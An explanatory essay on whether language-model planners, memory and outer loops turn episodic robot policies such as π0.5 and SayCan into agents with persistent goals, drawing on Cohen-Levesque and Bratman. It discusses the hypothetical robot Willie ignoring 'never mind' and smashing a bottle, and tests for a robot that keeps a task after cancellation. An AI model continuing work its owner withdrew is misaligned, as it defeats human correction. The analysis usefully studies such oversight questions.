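# Planners, memory and outer loops in robots: do they turn episodic policies into persistent agents?

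## What is an episodic robot policy?

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into movement. Many robots now use a single neural network for this, trained largely on recordings of people steering robots through chores. The network accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup" or "put the dishes in the sink". Such a policy is episodic, meaning that it works on one instruction until something stops it and keeps no record of it afterwards. Since 2022, engineers have added language models, checking routines and memory stores around these policies so that a robot can complete a long chore, recall an earlier one, or follow an instruction with no end date. It is an open question whether these additions produce an agent with lasting aims.

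### What goes in and what comes out

The motor policy is the learned controller that carries out a short instruction. In many recent systems it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. A well-documented example is *π0.5*, from the company Physical Intelligence, which controls wheeled robots with two arms (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The network receives images from a forward-facing camera and a camera on each wrist, the current positions of the joints, and a one-sentence instruction. It returns an "action chunk", a short run of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Each target is a list of 18 or 19 numbers, and simple controllers follow the targets at 50 a second. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions.

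In notation, the policy is a probability distribution:

π(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

Here o_t is the observation at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a_{t:t+H} is the chunk of actions over the next H steps. Imitation training adjusts the network to make the actions people demonstrated as probable as possible, given the observation and the instruction. The policy receives only the current observation and instruction, with no earlier observations, earlier instructions or record of what the robot has already done. Given the same observation and instruction, it therefore returns the same distribution over actions on the fortieth attempt as on the first.

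Episodic does not mean brief, though. π0.5 can also break up a job for itself. Given "clean the kitchen", the network first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then produces movements for that subtask alone:

π(a_{t:t+H}, ℓ̂ | o_t, ℓ) = π(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o_t, ℓ)

The symbol ℓ̂ stands for the subtask. Black and colleagues report that this method completed cleaning runs of 10 to 15 minutes in homes that were not in the training data. But both factors depend only on the present observation, so even a 15-minute run is a long series of decisions made without memory of earlier observations. Some of the faults they list may result from this. The robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, and sometimes its own arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

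π0.5 is no longer the newest design. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, gave its successor π0.6 a short video history and a running text summary, while noting that many leading VLAs still act on the current observation alone. The later model that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe also has the video history and takes richer prompts, where π0, π0.5 and π0.6 took only a short description of the task. These newer policies do keep something while they work. What they keep lasts for an episode at most, and Torne and colleagues leave memory that outlives the episode to future work.

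### What happens when the instruction ends

The formula above has no output that means "finished" and no step that fetches another task, so something outside a policy like π0.5 has to stop it. Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026), in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, run π0.5 for 300 control steps each time they call it, and a separate model then judges whether the job is done. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares a fixed number of steps with a time estimate from the planning model and with a detector that judges success. The detector did consistently well as long as its error rate stayed moderate. *ReViP* (2026) treats a policy as having declared completion once its actions stop changing much, but acknowledges that the network itself makes no such decision. If the arm has gone still but the goal is unmet, the result is a "false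 completion".

Engineers can train a policy to recognize when a task is over. *Echo* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds two numbers to every action in the chunk, a stop signal and a failure signal. A low stop signal means the robot should continue. A high stop signal means success if the failure signal is low, and a failure beyond repair if it is high. The labels come mostly from where recordings end. At the end of a successful demonstration, the target for the stop signal changes from 0 to 1. Failed runs, and runs in which an operator had to take over, supply the examples of failure. Ordinary training, which uses successful demonstrations and action targets, includes neither these labels nor the examples of failure.

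That recipe also doesn't teach a policy to wait. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave an empty instruction to six trained networks in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. All six moved the arm in every one of their 200 trials. π0.5 completed one of the ten tasks in 94% of its trials, most often putting the bowl on the plate. The networks move because their training data contain no examples of waiting. Every demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines delete the moments when the robot stands still. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six. When two versions of GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, received impossible instructions such as painting the cabinet red, they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of trials.

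When a robot puts a bowl on a plate unasked, this looks like a habit left over from training data rather than a sign that the robot wants the bowl there. In identical scenes, the favoured task varied between networks, and the outcome from a single starting position often changed with the random noise that the network samples. The experiment covers one simulated kitchen and networks tuned to it, so the percentages probably don't generalise far, but the lack of any built-in resting state follows from how engineers collect the data.

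An episode is one task, from instruction to stop, after which the policy keeps nothing. Liu and colleagues also count several subtasks in a row as one episode. A session is the time the robot's software runs without a reset, and it can contain many episodes. A skill is a short behaviour, such as "pick up the cup", that other software can call by name or by instruction. One VLA can supply many skills, since each instruction it reliably follows counts as one.

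### A child is coming over

Galanti and colleagues begin with a household request that shows the limits of an episodic policy. Someone tells the robot that a child is about to visit and asks it to put the toys on a plate and anything unsafe in a box. If the robot has only a motor policy, that policy receives just the current image and this one request.

It first has to infer which objects are meant, because nobody has named the doll or the glue. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, so it has some knowledge of toys and hazards, but training on demonstrations does not guarantee that it will use this knowledge when it moves the arm. When Galanti and colleagues gave abstract requests directly to π0.5 on a real robot, it made almost the same motion whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one, or everything except the cup. Of 150 trials across their test tasks, 125 failed.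 They traced 86 of those failures to a wrong or random object, 38 to reasoning or planning, and one to the grasp. They had designed most of the tasks to expose such weaknesses, so we can infer little about ordinary chores from the proportions, but the results suggest that moving the arm was rarely the first thing to go wrong.

A policy without memory can track some of its progress from the camera image alone. If a doll is on the plate, the image shows that it has been dealt with, and the policy can go on to the next toy. This fails when the image doesn't show the relevant fact. Once the glue is in a deep box, it may be hidden from every camera, and a napkin looks the same before and after the robot has checked beneath it.

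A policy without memory also has difficulty recovering from failure. If a grasp slips and leaves the scene unchanged, the policy receives the same image as before and is likely to repeat the failed grasp. Torne and colleagues tested this with chopsticks on a table of unfamiliar height. Even after extra training on human corrections, the version without memory could not keep track of which grasp height it had already tried, and it adapted much less well than the version with a short video history.

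Then the robot must stop once the table is safe, which may be some time after it looks tidy, because scissors could still be hidden behind a cereal packet. To stop at the right moment, the system needs the original purpose, some record of where it has looked, and a judgement that the search has met that purpose. A bare policy has the purpose only as a sentence that it may not be able to use, and it has no such record or judgement.

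### Why a policy with little history skips and repeats steps

Behind several of these failures is one piece of arithmetic. Let z be a fact that the present image does not reveal, such as whether the robot has already pressed a button. The people who gave the demonstrations knew z and acted on it. The network receives only the observation o and the instruction ℓ, so the closest it can come to imitating them is a mixture:

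π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_z P(z | o, ℓ) · π_demo(a | o, z, ℓ)

Here π_demo is the demonstrators' behaviour. If half of the training moments that look like this one came before the button press and half came after it, the best-fitting network divides its probability evenly between pressing the button and moving on. The robot may therefore skip the press or repeat it. Results from Torne and colleagues are consistent with this. When a person put an object in one of four drawers and the robot later had to fetch it, π0.6 without memory succeeded 25% of the time. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee, it succeeded 50% of the time. Guessing would give the same rates. They also note that without the video history, a robot could keep wiping a surface or washing a plate indefinitely, because nothing in the input showed how long it had been doing so.

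*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) gives an example of a policy skipping a step. In a household simulation, the robot had to walk up to a radio, pick it up, press its button and set it down. After picking up the radio, π0.5 wrote "place the radio on the table" as its next subtask and skipped the button. With a text record of completed steps, average success over the four stages rose from 30% to 40%. The evidence is thin because π0.5 picked up the radio in only 10% of trials and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Even with the record, the robot pressed the button in only 10% of trials, because a note that pressing comes next doesn't help the robot line up its finger with the button.

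Torne and colleagues explain why designers avoid the obvious remedy of feeding the network everything it has seen. A robot has a few hundred milliseconds to choose its next movements, and each added frame slows the network down. Policies given long histories can also fall into "causal confusion", in which the network learns to copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the scene.

### The parts around the policy

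So engineers usually put the missing functions outside the policy. A planner, usually a language model or vision-language model, chooses the next subtask and judges when the whole task is done. The outer loop is the repeated cycle of observing, choosing a subtask, executing it and checking the result. That last step, verification, uses sensor evidence to check whether an action had its intended effect. The harness is the software that supplies the planner with its context, tools, memory and checks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) treats a record that the robot picked up a cup as different from evidence that the cup is in its gripper now. A good harness has to keep the two separate, because a robot can drop the cup after grasping it.

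Memory in the harness is either task memory or persistent memory. Task memory lasts for one episode and records things like which toys are already on the plate. Persistent memory, such as a map of the house or a list of the owner's preferences, remains after the episode ends.

In the system that Galanti and colleagues built, the planner reads the request about the child, looks at the table and sends the policy a subtask such as "put the doll on the plate". It then inspects the result and picks the next subtask. The policy is π0.5, a network that moves the arm by learned control and that they used without further training. It never receives the original request or the purpose of making the table safe for a child. That purpose is in the planner's context, as text that a person supplied.

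### Information, goals and learned changes

Saying that a robot "persists" can mean that it keeps information, such as that the glue is in the box or that the owner dislikes having the radio moved. It can also mean that the robot keeps a goal, such as keeping sharp objects out of reach tomorrow without being asked again. Roughly, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, or until the reason for it lapses. Or it can mean that experience has changed the network itself, a change that would remain even if every log were deleted. Ai and colleagues describe talking π0.7 step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, then using such coaching to train a model that issues the steps. The robot can then do the job without a coach.

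A robot can have memory, a lasting goal or the ability to improve without having the others. It can hold a year-old map of a house and have no task there. A scheduler can send the same instruction every morning to a planner that retains nothing from the day before. A retrained network may grip better and still need a new instruction for each task. Evidence that a robot remembers or improves is therefore not enough to show that it has a lasting goal.

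π0.5 by itself has no lasting goals, for the plain reason that it has nowhere to keep one. Is that still true of the robot once a loop and a memory surround the policy? One answer is that nothing important has changed: the goal is a line of text that somebody typed, and the policy still gets one short instruction at a time. Another is that the policy was the wrong thing to ask about, much as nobody settles whether a person has plans by examining the spinal cord. The question becomes harder to avoid as the work grows. Grid Robotics ranks delegated work on a ladder that runs from single movements through tasks and workflows to standing roles, such as responsibility for a household's breakfast, and it treats the top rung as the direction for research.

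The answer matters for safety. A system that serves one request and stops is easier to bound because its operators can inspect the request, limit the time and check the result. A system that pursues aims over weeks can act without a recent request, based on records that nobody has read recently.

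## What would count as a persistent goal in a robot?

Computer scientists defined persistent goals long before robots used language models to plan. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) sought to specify when an artificial agent may give up a goal. Their example was a household robot called Willie, whose story Payne (2013) quotes at length in *Practical Reasoning Agents*. Willie agrees to bring its owner a beer but then decides to do something else, and twenty minutes later the beer has not arrived. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed. The next time, the owner hears which brand is coming and says "never mind", but Willie brings it anyway. After further changes, Willie fetches the owner's last bottle, deliberately smashes it and rolls away. It explains that a commitment ends once it is fulfilled or impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one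 impossible.

A usable definition has to rule out all of this behaviour.

### The definition, clause by clause

Let x be the agent and p the state it is supposed to bring about, such as "the glue is in the box". Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates the 1990 formula. In a lighter notation, with B_x for what the agent believes and G_x for what it has as a goal, it becomes:

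Persist_x(p) = G_x(later p) ∧ B_x(¬p) ∧ { [B_x(p) ∨ B_x(□¬p)] before ¬G_x(later p) }

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and □ "always, from now on". In words:

- The agent has the goal that p, which is false now, becomes true later.
- The agent believes that p is false now.
- Before the agent stops having the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

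Finding something better to do is not on the list of permitted exits, so the Willie that wandered off had no persistent goal.

In this theory, an agent selects some of the futures it considers possible, and it has p as a goal if p comes about in every future it has selected. A robot that smashes the last bottle, knowing that no beer can then arrive, has selected a future without beer. This means it had already dropped the goal of delivering beer, before it had grounds to.

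The Willie that ignored "never mind" kept its commitment perfectly well, which is the problem. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the formula with room for a reason, q:

Persist_x(p, q) = B_x(¬p) ∧ G_x(◇p) ∧ { G_x(◇p) until [B_x(p) ∨ B_x(□¬p) ∨ B_x(¬q)] }

Here ◇ means "at some point". The agent keeps the goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. If q is "the owner still wants a beer", the robot drops the goal when the owner says "never mind". The reason q can also be another goal. For example, a robot might look for a cloth only while it still has the goal of wiping the table. Levesque and colleagues call a commitment without such a reason "fanatical".

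Creel cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that we may ascribe beliefs or wants to a machine when doing so tells us the same thing about the machine as it would about a person. By this rule, if x is a robot with a planner, "x believes" means roughly that some part of the system carries the information and that the information changes what the robot does next. This doesn't imply that the robot has experiences, and the belief doesn't have to be true. A robot that wrongly concludes that the glue is in the box may drop the goal, but it still had a persistent goal until then.

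The definition specifies in detail when an agent may drop a goal but requires very little about pursuing it. Creel recounts an objection from Munindar Singh, another computer scientist. Cohen and Levesque had proved that if an agent has a persistent goal, is never mistaken in believing it achieved, and will not come to believe it impossible before dropping it, then the goal eventually comes true. Singh's counterexample was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then Germany's chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. The theorem implies that Kohl will get there, even if nobody does anything to bring it about and Kohl doesn't know about the goal. Singh attributed the problem partly to an assumption that agents eventually drop every goal of this kind, which was meant to rule out endless procrastination but doesn't. Similarly, the line "tidy the garage" could stay in a robot's task file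 for a year without affecting anything the robot does, and it would be odd to call that a goal of the robot's.

Creel also points out that an agent need not be aware of the clause about giving up, and so can be wrong about its own commitments. This is a reason to put little weight on what a language-model planner writes when asked whether it is committed to a task, and to look instead at what makes it stop pursuing the task.

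### Commitments that shape other plans

Cohen and Levesque were trying to formalize the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, which contains much of what the formula lacks. Payne quotes Bratman's example of playing basketball in the afternoon. Bratman's desire to play has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled, and he normally stops weighing it up and goes when the time comes.

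In the meantime the intention affects his other reasoning. Plans are usually partial, and *The Stability of Intentions* describes how they leave the planner to work out the means in time. They also act as a "filter of admissibility", which removes options that conflict with what the agent has already settled. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give an engineering reason for having plans. An agent with limited time and computing power cannot reconsider everything, and a major function of its plans is to limit further reasoning.

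A robot that intends to serve breakfast at eight should check beforehand that there are clean bowls, and it should not start mopping the kitchen floor at 7:50. If the planner's prompt includes the breakfast goal but the planner chooses to mop then anyway, the written goal is not working as an intention. An observer can test this without asking the robot anything.

Bratman's account also does not count side effects as intended. A person who intends to visit the dentist and knows that it will hurt does not intend the pain. Similarly, a robot may frighten the cat every time it vacuums, even for years, without having any goal that concerns the cat.

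### How stubborn should the agent be?

Cohen and Levesque built persistence into the definition of a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated it as a setting that a designer can choose. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and a BDI agent is a program that keeps track of each separately. Leaving out their notation for branching futures, their three commitment strategies are:

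| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention to bring about p until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes p |
| Single-minded | it believes p, or no longer believes p is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes p, or no longer has p as a goal |

Suppose somebody has taken the glue to work. A blindly committed robot keeps searching the house for it. A single-minded robot stops once it concludes that the glue is out of reach. An open-minded robot can also stop because the child's visit is cancelled and it has dropped the goal of making the table safe. Rao and Georgeff match two of Cohen and Levesque's agents to these types, provided the agents' beliefs are correct: the fanatical agent is single-minded, and the agent whose commitment depends on a reason is open-minded. Payne uses "fanatical" for blind commitment, so the word is best avoided. An agent might also mix these strategies, for example by being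 free to change its ends but refusing to reconsider its chosen means.

Payne shows where these strategies sit in a program. The simplest control loop observes the world, picks an intention, makes a plan and executes all of it. A better one observes again after each action and replans if the rest of the plan no longer works, but it never checks whether the intention still makes sense. The single-minded version also stops if the intention has succeeded or become impossible. The outer loop around a present-day robot has a similar structure, with a vision-language model making these checks from camera images. A designer who writes "stop after three failed attempts" into the harness has therefore chosen a commitment strategy.

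### Goals that are never finished

The goals discussed so far are achievement goals, in which the agent wants something that is not yet true. A maintenance goal is a goal to keep something true, such as a hallway being clear. The 1990 definition of a persistent goal covers only achievement goals, because it requires the agent to believe that p is false. Taken literally, it implies that a robot that keeps a hallway clear has no persistent goal while the hallway is clear. The robot acquires one when somebody drops a school bag there and loses it once the bag is put away.

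Looking after a hallway is a goal with no end, and the formal theories handle such goals awkwardly. Rao and Georgeff include an axiom that an agent eventually gives up every intention. They note that this covers intentions that serve maintenance goals, and suggest a restriction for anyone who objects. Later work on belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming accommodated these goals better. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* covers both monitoring and accomplishment goals, and specifies how an agent suspends or aborts each kind.

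For robots, it makes sense to drop the requirement that p be false and to let the goal continue after p is achieved. An agent then has a persistent maintenance goal if it acts to preserve or restore p whenever it believes that p is about to fail or has failed, and keeps doing so until it believes that p can no longer be kept true or that the reason for the goal has lapsed. Many standing instructions have this form. It is hard to tell a robot with such a goal from one that is merely switched on, since both may do nothing for hours.

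### Four hard cases

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years, which makes it more persistent than most robots. Creel notes that a common definition of an agent is broad enough to include thermostats, but that nobody needs to talk about beliefs and goals to study one. The definitions above help explain why. If a window is open in January, the thermostat keeps the heating on indefinitely, because it can't represent that the target is out of reach or that the family has moved out. It has one response and never has to find another. Calling its set point a goal isn't a factual mistake, but it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the wiring diagram.

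**A scheduled robot vacuum.** A simple model starts at nine each morning, even if the owner vacuumed at a quarter to nine. Its schedule persists, but it has no goal of keeping the floor clean, because it has no belief about whether the floor is clean. A vacuum that inspected the floor, skipped the days when it was clean and came back for a spill at noon would be much closer to having a maintenance goal, even if it ran less often.

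**A robot that retries a failed grasp.** This is weaker evidence of a persistent goal than it seems, even though retrying is one of the marks of intention on Bratman's account. Payne writes that an agent whose first attempt fails will try an *alternative* plan, whereas a motor policy with no memory is likely to repeat the grasp that slipped. Better evidence would be a robot that tries a different grip or its other hand, stops once a person has put the cup where it belongs, and eventually concludes that the cup is glued to the table if it is. The version of π0.6 with a short video history showed the beginnings of this within a single episode when it adapted its grasp height after failing to pick up a chopstick.

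Suppose the power fails while a robot is clearing a table. When it comes back, the harness reads a file that lists the finished steps and passes the rest to the planner. Whether the goal persisted depends on what x stands for in the formula. If x is the language model, nothing carried over, and a fresh call to the model received some text. If x is the whole robot, including its files, the goal persisted much as a person's plans survive a night's sleep. Neither reading is wrong, and much of the disagreement about whether robots have goals comes from switching between them. Another test works under either reading. If somebody cleared the table during the blackout, the robot has resumed the goal, and not just the list of steps, if it looks at the table, finds the work done and stops instead of continuing with the next step.

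### Where a goal can sit

*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a mobile robot whose reasoning system explicitly represented its beliefs, desires and intentions. An engineer can look up what such a robot intends. Robots built around neural networks have no single place to check for intentions, but there are four places an engineer could look.

The goal may be in the **model weights**, the numbers set by training in the planner or motor policy. These contain a tendency to put bowls on plates, and would also contain a trained tendency to keep rooms tidy. The goal may be in the **planner's current context**, the text and images the model receives at each call, as with the request to make a table safe for a child. It may be in an **external record**, such as a task queue, a calendar or a file of household rules, which the harness copies into the context when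 needed. Or the **people who give orders** may hold the goal. A robot that sets the table every evening because somebody asks it to each time need not have any goal between evenings.

In practice, a robot's files and weights work together. A file may contain the words "keep scissors away from the children", but the weights determine what the robot treats as scissors and make it generally inclined to follow instructions in files. To locate the goal, we can ask which part someone would have to change for the robot to pursue a different goal with the same competence. If editing one line of the file makes the robot water plants instead of hiding scissors, the goal was in the file.

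### Four tests

Four interventions can help to locate a goal. If it sat entirely in one place, they should come out roughly as follows.

| Where the goal sits | Replace the model | Erase the memory | Withdraw the instruction | Leave the robot idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Pursuit stops or changes | Pursuit continues | Pursuit may continue | Robot may start work unprompted |
| Planner's context | Continues if the new model gets the same text | Stops when the context goes | Stops if the withdrawal reaches the context | Continues until the session ends |
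| External record | Continues | Survives the loss of the context, stops when the record goes | Continues until someone updates the record | Resumes whenever the harness reads the record |
| People | Continues if they keep asking | Continues once they ask again | Stops | Nothing happens |

Real results will be messier, and each test has its own way of misleading.

An experimenter can replace the planner with another model of similar ability while keeping the prompts, files and people the same. If the robot keeps collecting toys, the goal did not depend on anything unique to the old planner's weights. Those weights may still have contributed, since two models trained on similar data can both tend to tidy. The motor policy also has its own weights, which need a separate swap. If the robot stops, the goal may have depended on the old planner's weights, or the new model may be misreading the file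 format. Giving the new model an unrelated task through the same files would distinguish between these explanations.

**Erasing the memory** works best in two stages, first clearing the context and then deleting the stored records. A robot that recovers from the first but not the second was relying on the records. But it may have needed them for information and not for the goal, since a robot that has lost its map of the house will also stop tidying bedrooms. Deleting the map and the task list separately would show which mattered. A robot that carries on after losing everything is more interesting, but ordinary explanations need to be ruled out first. Someone may have missed a copy on a server, or the half-cleared table may be enough to prompt a model to finish clearing it.

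**Withdraw the instruction.** Here a person cancels the task outright, rather than just not repeating it. If the robot stops at once, that shows its goal depended on the person, but the robot may still have had a goal of its own. Under the definition with a reason attached, if q is "the owner wants this done", a persistent goal requires the robot to drop it when the owner stops wanting it, as Willie's owner hoped it would.

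A robot that continues a task after someone cancels it is the most important case for safety, and also the easiest to misinterpret. The cancellation may not have reached the planner, or an old queue entry may have restarted the task. Before concluding that the goal persists independently of the instruction, an experimenter would want to confirm that the cancellation was in the planner's context, then block the robot's current method and see whether it finds another. A stale queue could explain continued movement, but it would be hard to explain a new method that way if the planner had the cancellation in its context.

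One test is to leave the robot switched on without asking it for anything. If it does nothing, it may have no goal, or it may have a maintenance goal that is currently satisfied. To distinguish these, a tester can disturb something, for instance by leaving a bag in the hallway, and wait. Movement alone is not enough, because a timer could have set it off, and the six networks that Jang and colleagues tested all moved the arm when the instruction was empty. Movement would count if it began because the bag was there, changed when the direct route was blocked, and ended when the hallway was clear.

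## How did SayCan and Inner Monologue chain skills into long tasks?

Researchers began using language models to pick a robot's next skill in 2022. The first well-known example was SayCan, which Google researchers built with the robot maker Everyday Robots and described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ichter, Brohan et al., 2023). The robot had one arm on a wheeled base and skills for following short commands such as "pick up the apple", but those skills alone were no use for a request like "I spilled my drink, can you help?"

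Language models had the opposite problem. Their training text included a great deal about spills, but they had no information about this robot or this kitchen. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that GPT-3's response to the request about the drink suggested a vacuum cleaner, which the robot didn't have, and that the response from FLAN, a Google model, was an apology for the spill.

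### Scoring a list of skills

SayCan does not let the language model write a plan freely. It works from a fixed list of skills, each with a policy that carries it out, a short description in words, and a function that estimates whether the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. Robotics researchers call that estimate an affordance, a psychologist's term for what an animal's surroundings allow it to do. One pass through the loop goes like this:

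1. The program places the user's request in a prompt, below 17 worked examples of other requests and the steps that satisfy them.
2. The language model computes, for every skill on the list, how probable its description is as the next piece of text.
3. The affordance functions estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current situation.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill and runs the skill with the highest product.
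5. It adds that skill's description to the prompt as the next numbered step, and starts again from step 2.

"Done" is also on the list, and the task ends when "done" wins. As a formula, the program chooses the skill

k* = argmax_k P_LM(ℓ_k | i, h) · P(c_k | s, ℓ_k)

Here i is the user's request, h is the list of steps chosen so far, ℓ_k is the description of skill k, s is the present state of the robot and its surroundings, and c_k is the event that skill k succeeds. The two factors are multiplied because a skill helps only if it is relevant and also works. The first factor is a rough measure of relevance, since the model measures how likely some words are to follow others. The team found that a misspelling in a skill's name, or "a" where "an" belonged, could distort the scores.

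Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is across the room. With invented numbers, the first pass might look like this:

| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Find a coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" higher, but there is no sponge within reach, so the robot chooses "find a sponge". It drives to the sponge, and the prompt now ends with "1. find a sponge". On the second pass, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.80 for language and 0.85 for affordance, and the product, 0.68, would easily be the highest. The web page for the team's conference submission, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), shows a real case in which the affordance scores outweighed the language model's high score for picking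 up a sponge that the robot had not yet found.

The affordance for picking things up came from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from trial and error. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, so the network's predicted reward (its "value") is roughly the probability of success. The raw values needed adjusting to serve as probabilities, so the team converted each value v to (v − 0.2)/0.3, cut off at 0 and 1.

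Most of the other affordances were set by simple rules rather than learned. Driving somewhere got a score based on distance. Putting an object down always got 1, because the team found that the language model already suggested it only after a pick. "Done" always got 0.1, so that the robot would stop when nothing else looked possible.

### 101 requests in two kitchens

The team tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where it had also trained the skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each run, and two of them had to agree that it had succeeded. They judged the plan (whether these were the right skills) separately from the execution (whether the robot did what the person asked).

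SayCan's published totals depend on which language model it used. The totals used here, 84% for planning and 74% for execution, are from Ichter and Hausman and are for SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. The conference submission page and the lecture slides of a co-author, Xia (2023), *Embodied Reasoning Through Planning with Language and Vision Foundation Models*, give 70% and 61%, which are for the same system with the smaller FLAN in place of PaLM.

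In the mock kitchen, the results with PaLM were:

| Family of requests | Number | Right plan | Carried out | Right plan without affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Vague nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 53% |
| Unusual verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% |
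| Varied starting points | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| Wording from the public | 15 | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 67% |

Without affordances, the share of wrong plans doubled from 16% to 33%. Affordances corrected only one plan out of 15 on the long tasks, so most of the benefit came from other tasks. They helped most when the starting point varied, raising the number of correct plans from two to seven out of 11. This makes sense because a request to put a can on the counter has the same wording whether or not the robot is already holding the can, and only the affordances reflect the difference. The overall benefit was smaller when the team compared affordances with a method that let PaLM write its steps freely and matched each one to the most similar skill on the list. That method got 74% of plans right, ten points fewer than with affordances.

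The planner made a much bigger difference. When the motor policy received the full request directly, it completed none of the 101. Replacing each request with the most similar command or sequence of commands available to the system raised this to 9%. The policy had been trained on short commands, so its poor performance was expected, but the comparison shows that the robot already had the skills for most of these chores and lacked a way to select and order them.

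In the real kitchen, planning success fell only to 81%, while execution success fell to 60%. The gap was wider for drawer tasks. The plan was right in all 21 trials, but the robot carried it out in only 33% of them. It often failed because it hadn't opened the drawer far enough.

Stopping at the right time was harder than choosing the next step. Most failures on long tasks came from the language model ending too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. In a separate text-only test on 50 requests, PaLM with no worked examples in its prompt chose the right steps about half the time, but chose the right steps and then "done" only 10% of the time. With all 17 examples, it did both 88% of the time. SayCan therefore determined when a task was finished mostly by imitating where the lists in its prompt ended.

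### When a step fails

SayCan did not check whether a skill had worked. After the robot tried to pick up the sponge, the program added "2. pick up the sponge" to the prompt whether or not the gripper held anything. The next step would normally be "bring it to you". The affordance score for driving depended on distance, so an empty gripper would not have lowered it, and the score for putting the sponge down was always 1. The robot could therefore drive to the user with an empty gripper, perform the put-down motion and finish, and the prompt would still describe a completed task.

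SayCan's only record of progress toward its goal was the list of commands it had issued. A later affordance could sometimes expose a mistake, for example if the next skill needed an object that wasn't there, but the system could not reliably recover when a skill failed despite a high score.

This matters more as tasks get longer. In one SayCan demonstration, the robot took eight steps to throw away a spilled can and fetch something to clean with. If each skill works 90% of the time and nothing corrects a failure, all eight steps succeed about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If the robot notices every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 92% of the time. The 92% figure is optimistic because it requires the second attempt to be independent of the first, which is rarely true of a policy without memory.

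### Writing the results into the prompt

In July 2022, many of the same researchers released a system that reported back to the planner. Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Inner Monologue*, left the language model frozen and kept adding text to its prompt about what had happened. They studied three sources of feedback:

- **Success detection** gives a yes or no on whether the last action worked.
- **Passive scene description** lists what is in view after each step, such as the objects an image recognizer has found.
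- **Active scene description** lets the language model ask a question in its own words. A person or a model that answers questions about images then replies.

Inner Monologue gave the model different combinations of feedback in three settings. On a simulated table, the model received a scene description after every step and wrote down which parts of the goal remained, in tasks such as putting blocks in bowls of the same colour. On a real table, where one object can hide another, it received lists of visible and hidden objects and the result of each action. In the kitchen, Inner Monologue built on SayCan and added success detection. If the detector detected a failed grasp, the result went into the prompt, and the model could choose the grasp again instead of moving on.

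Huang and colleagues also deliberately disturbed the pick-and-place skill on the real table. In the kitchen, where failures were already common, people intervened to make the robot's skills fail. The robot still completed tasks such as putting a can of coke in the top drawer, because the planner could respond to the failure. Huang and colleagues report that feedback significantly improved the completion of instructions in all three settings. Deliberate interference is a fair test of recovery, but it is bound to favour a system with feedback, and it doesn't show how often a robot would need to recover in an ordinary kitchen.

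Feedback can also cause new failures. If a detector wrongly reports success, the prompt contains a false entry, as it does in SayCan when a skill fails. If it wrongly reports failure, the robot may try to pick up a can it is already holding. When a person answers the model's questions, that person is doing part of the robot's perception, so success is weaker evidence of what the robot could do alone.

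### Changed and impossible goals

Some of Inner Monologue's most relevant results for persistence come from situations that the examples in its prompt did not cover. In one demonstration, a person changed the goal while the robot was working, then told it to "finish the previous task", and the planner switched tasks both times. In another, a person said "please stop" and the planner chose "done".

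In a third demonstration, the instruction was to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. The planner first chose a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy for the robot to lift. The attempt failed, and the planner received a hint that the block was too heavy. It then proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task.

This resembles commitment as Bratman and Payne describe it, since the planner kept its goal while changing how it pursued it. When told "please stop", it also stopped, which Willie the beer-fetching robot had failed to do.

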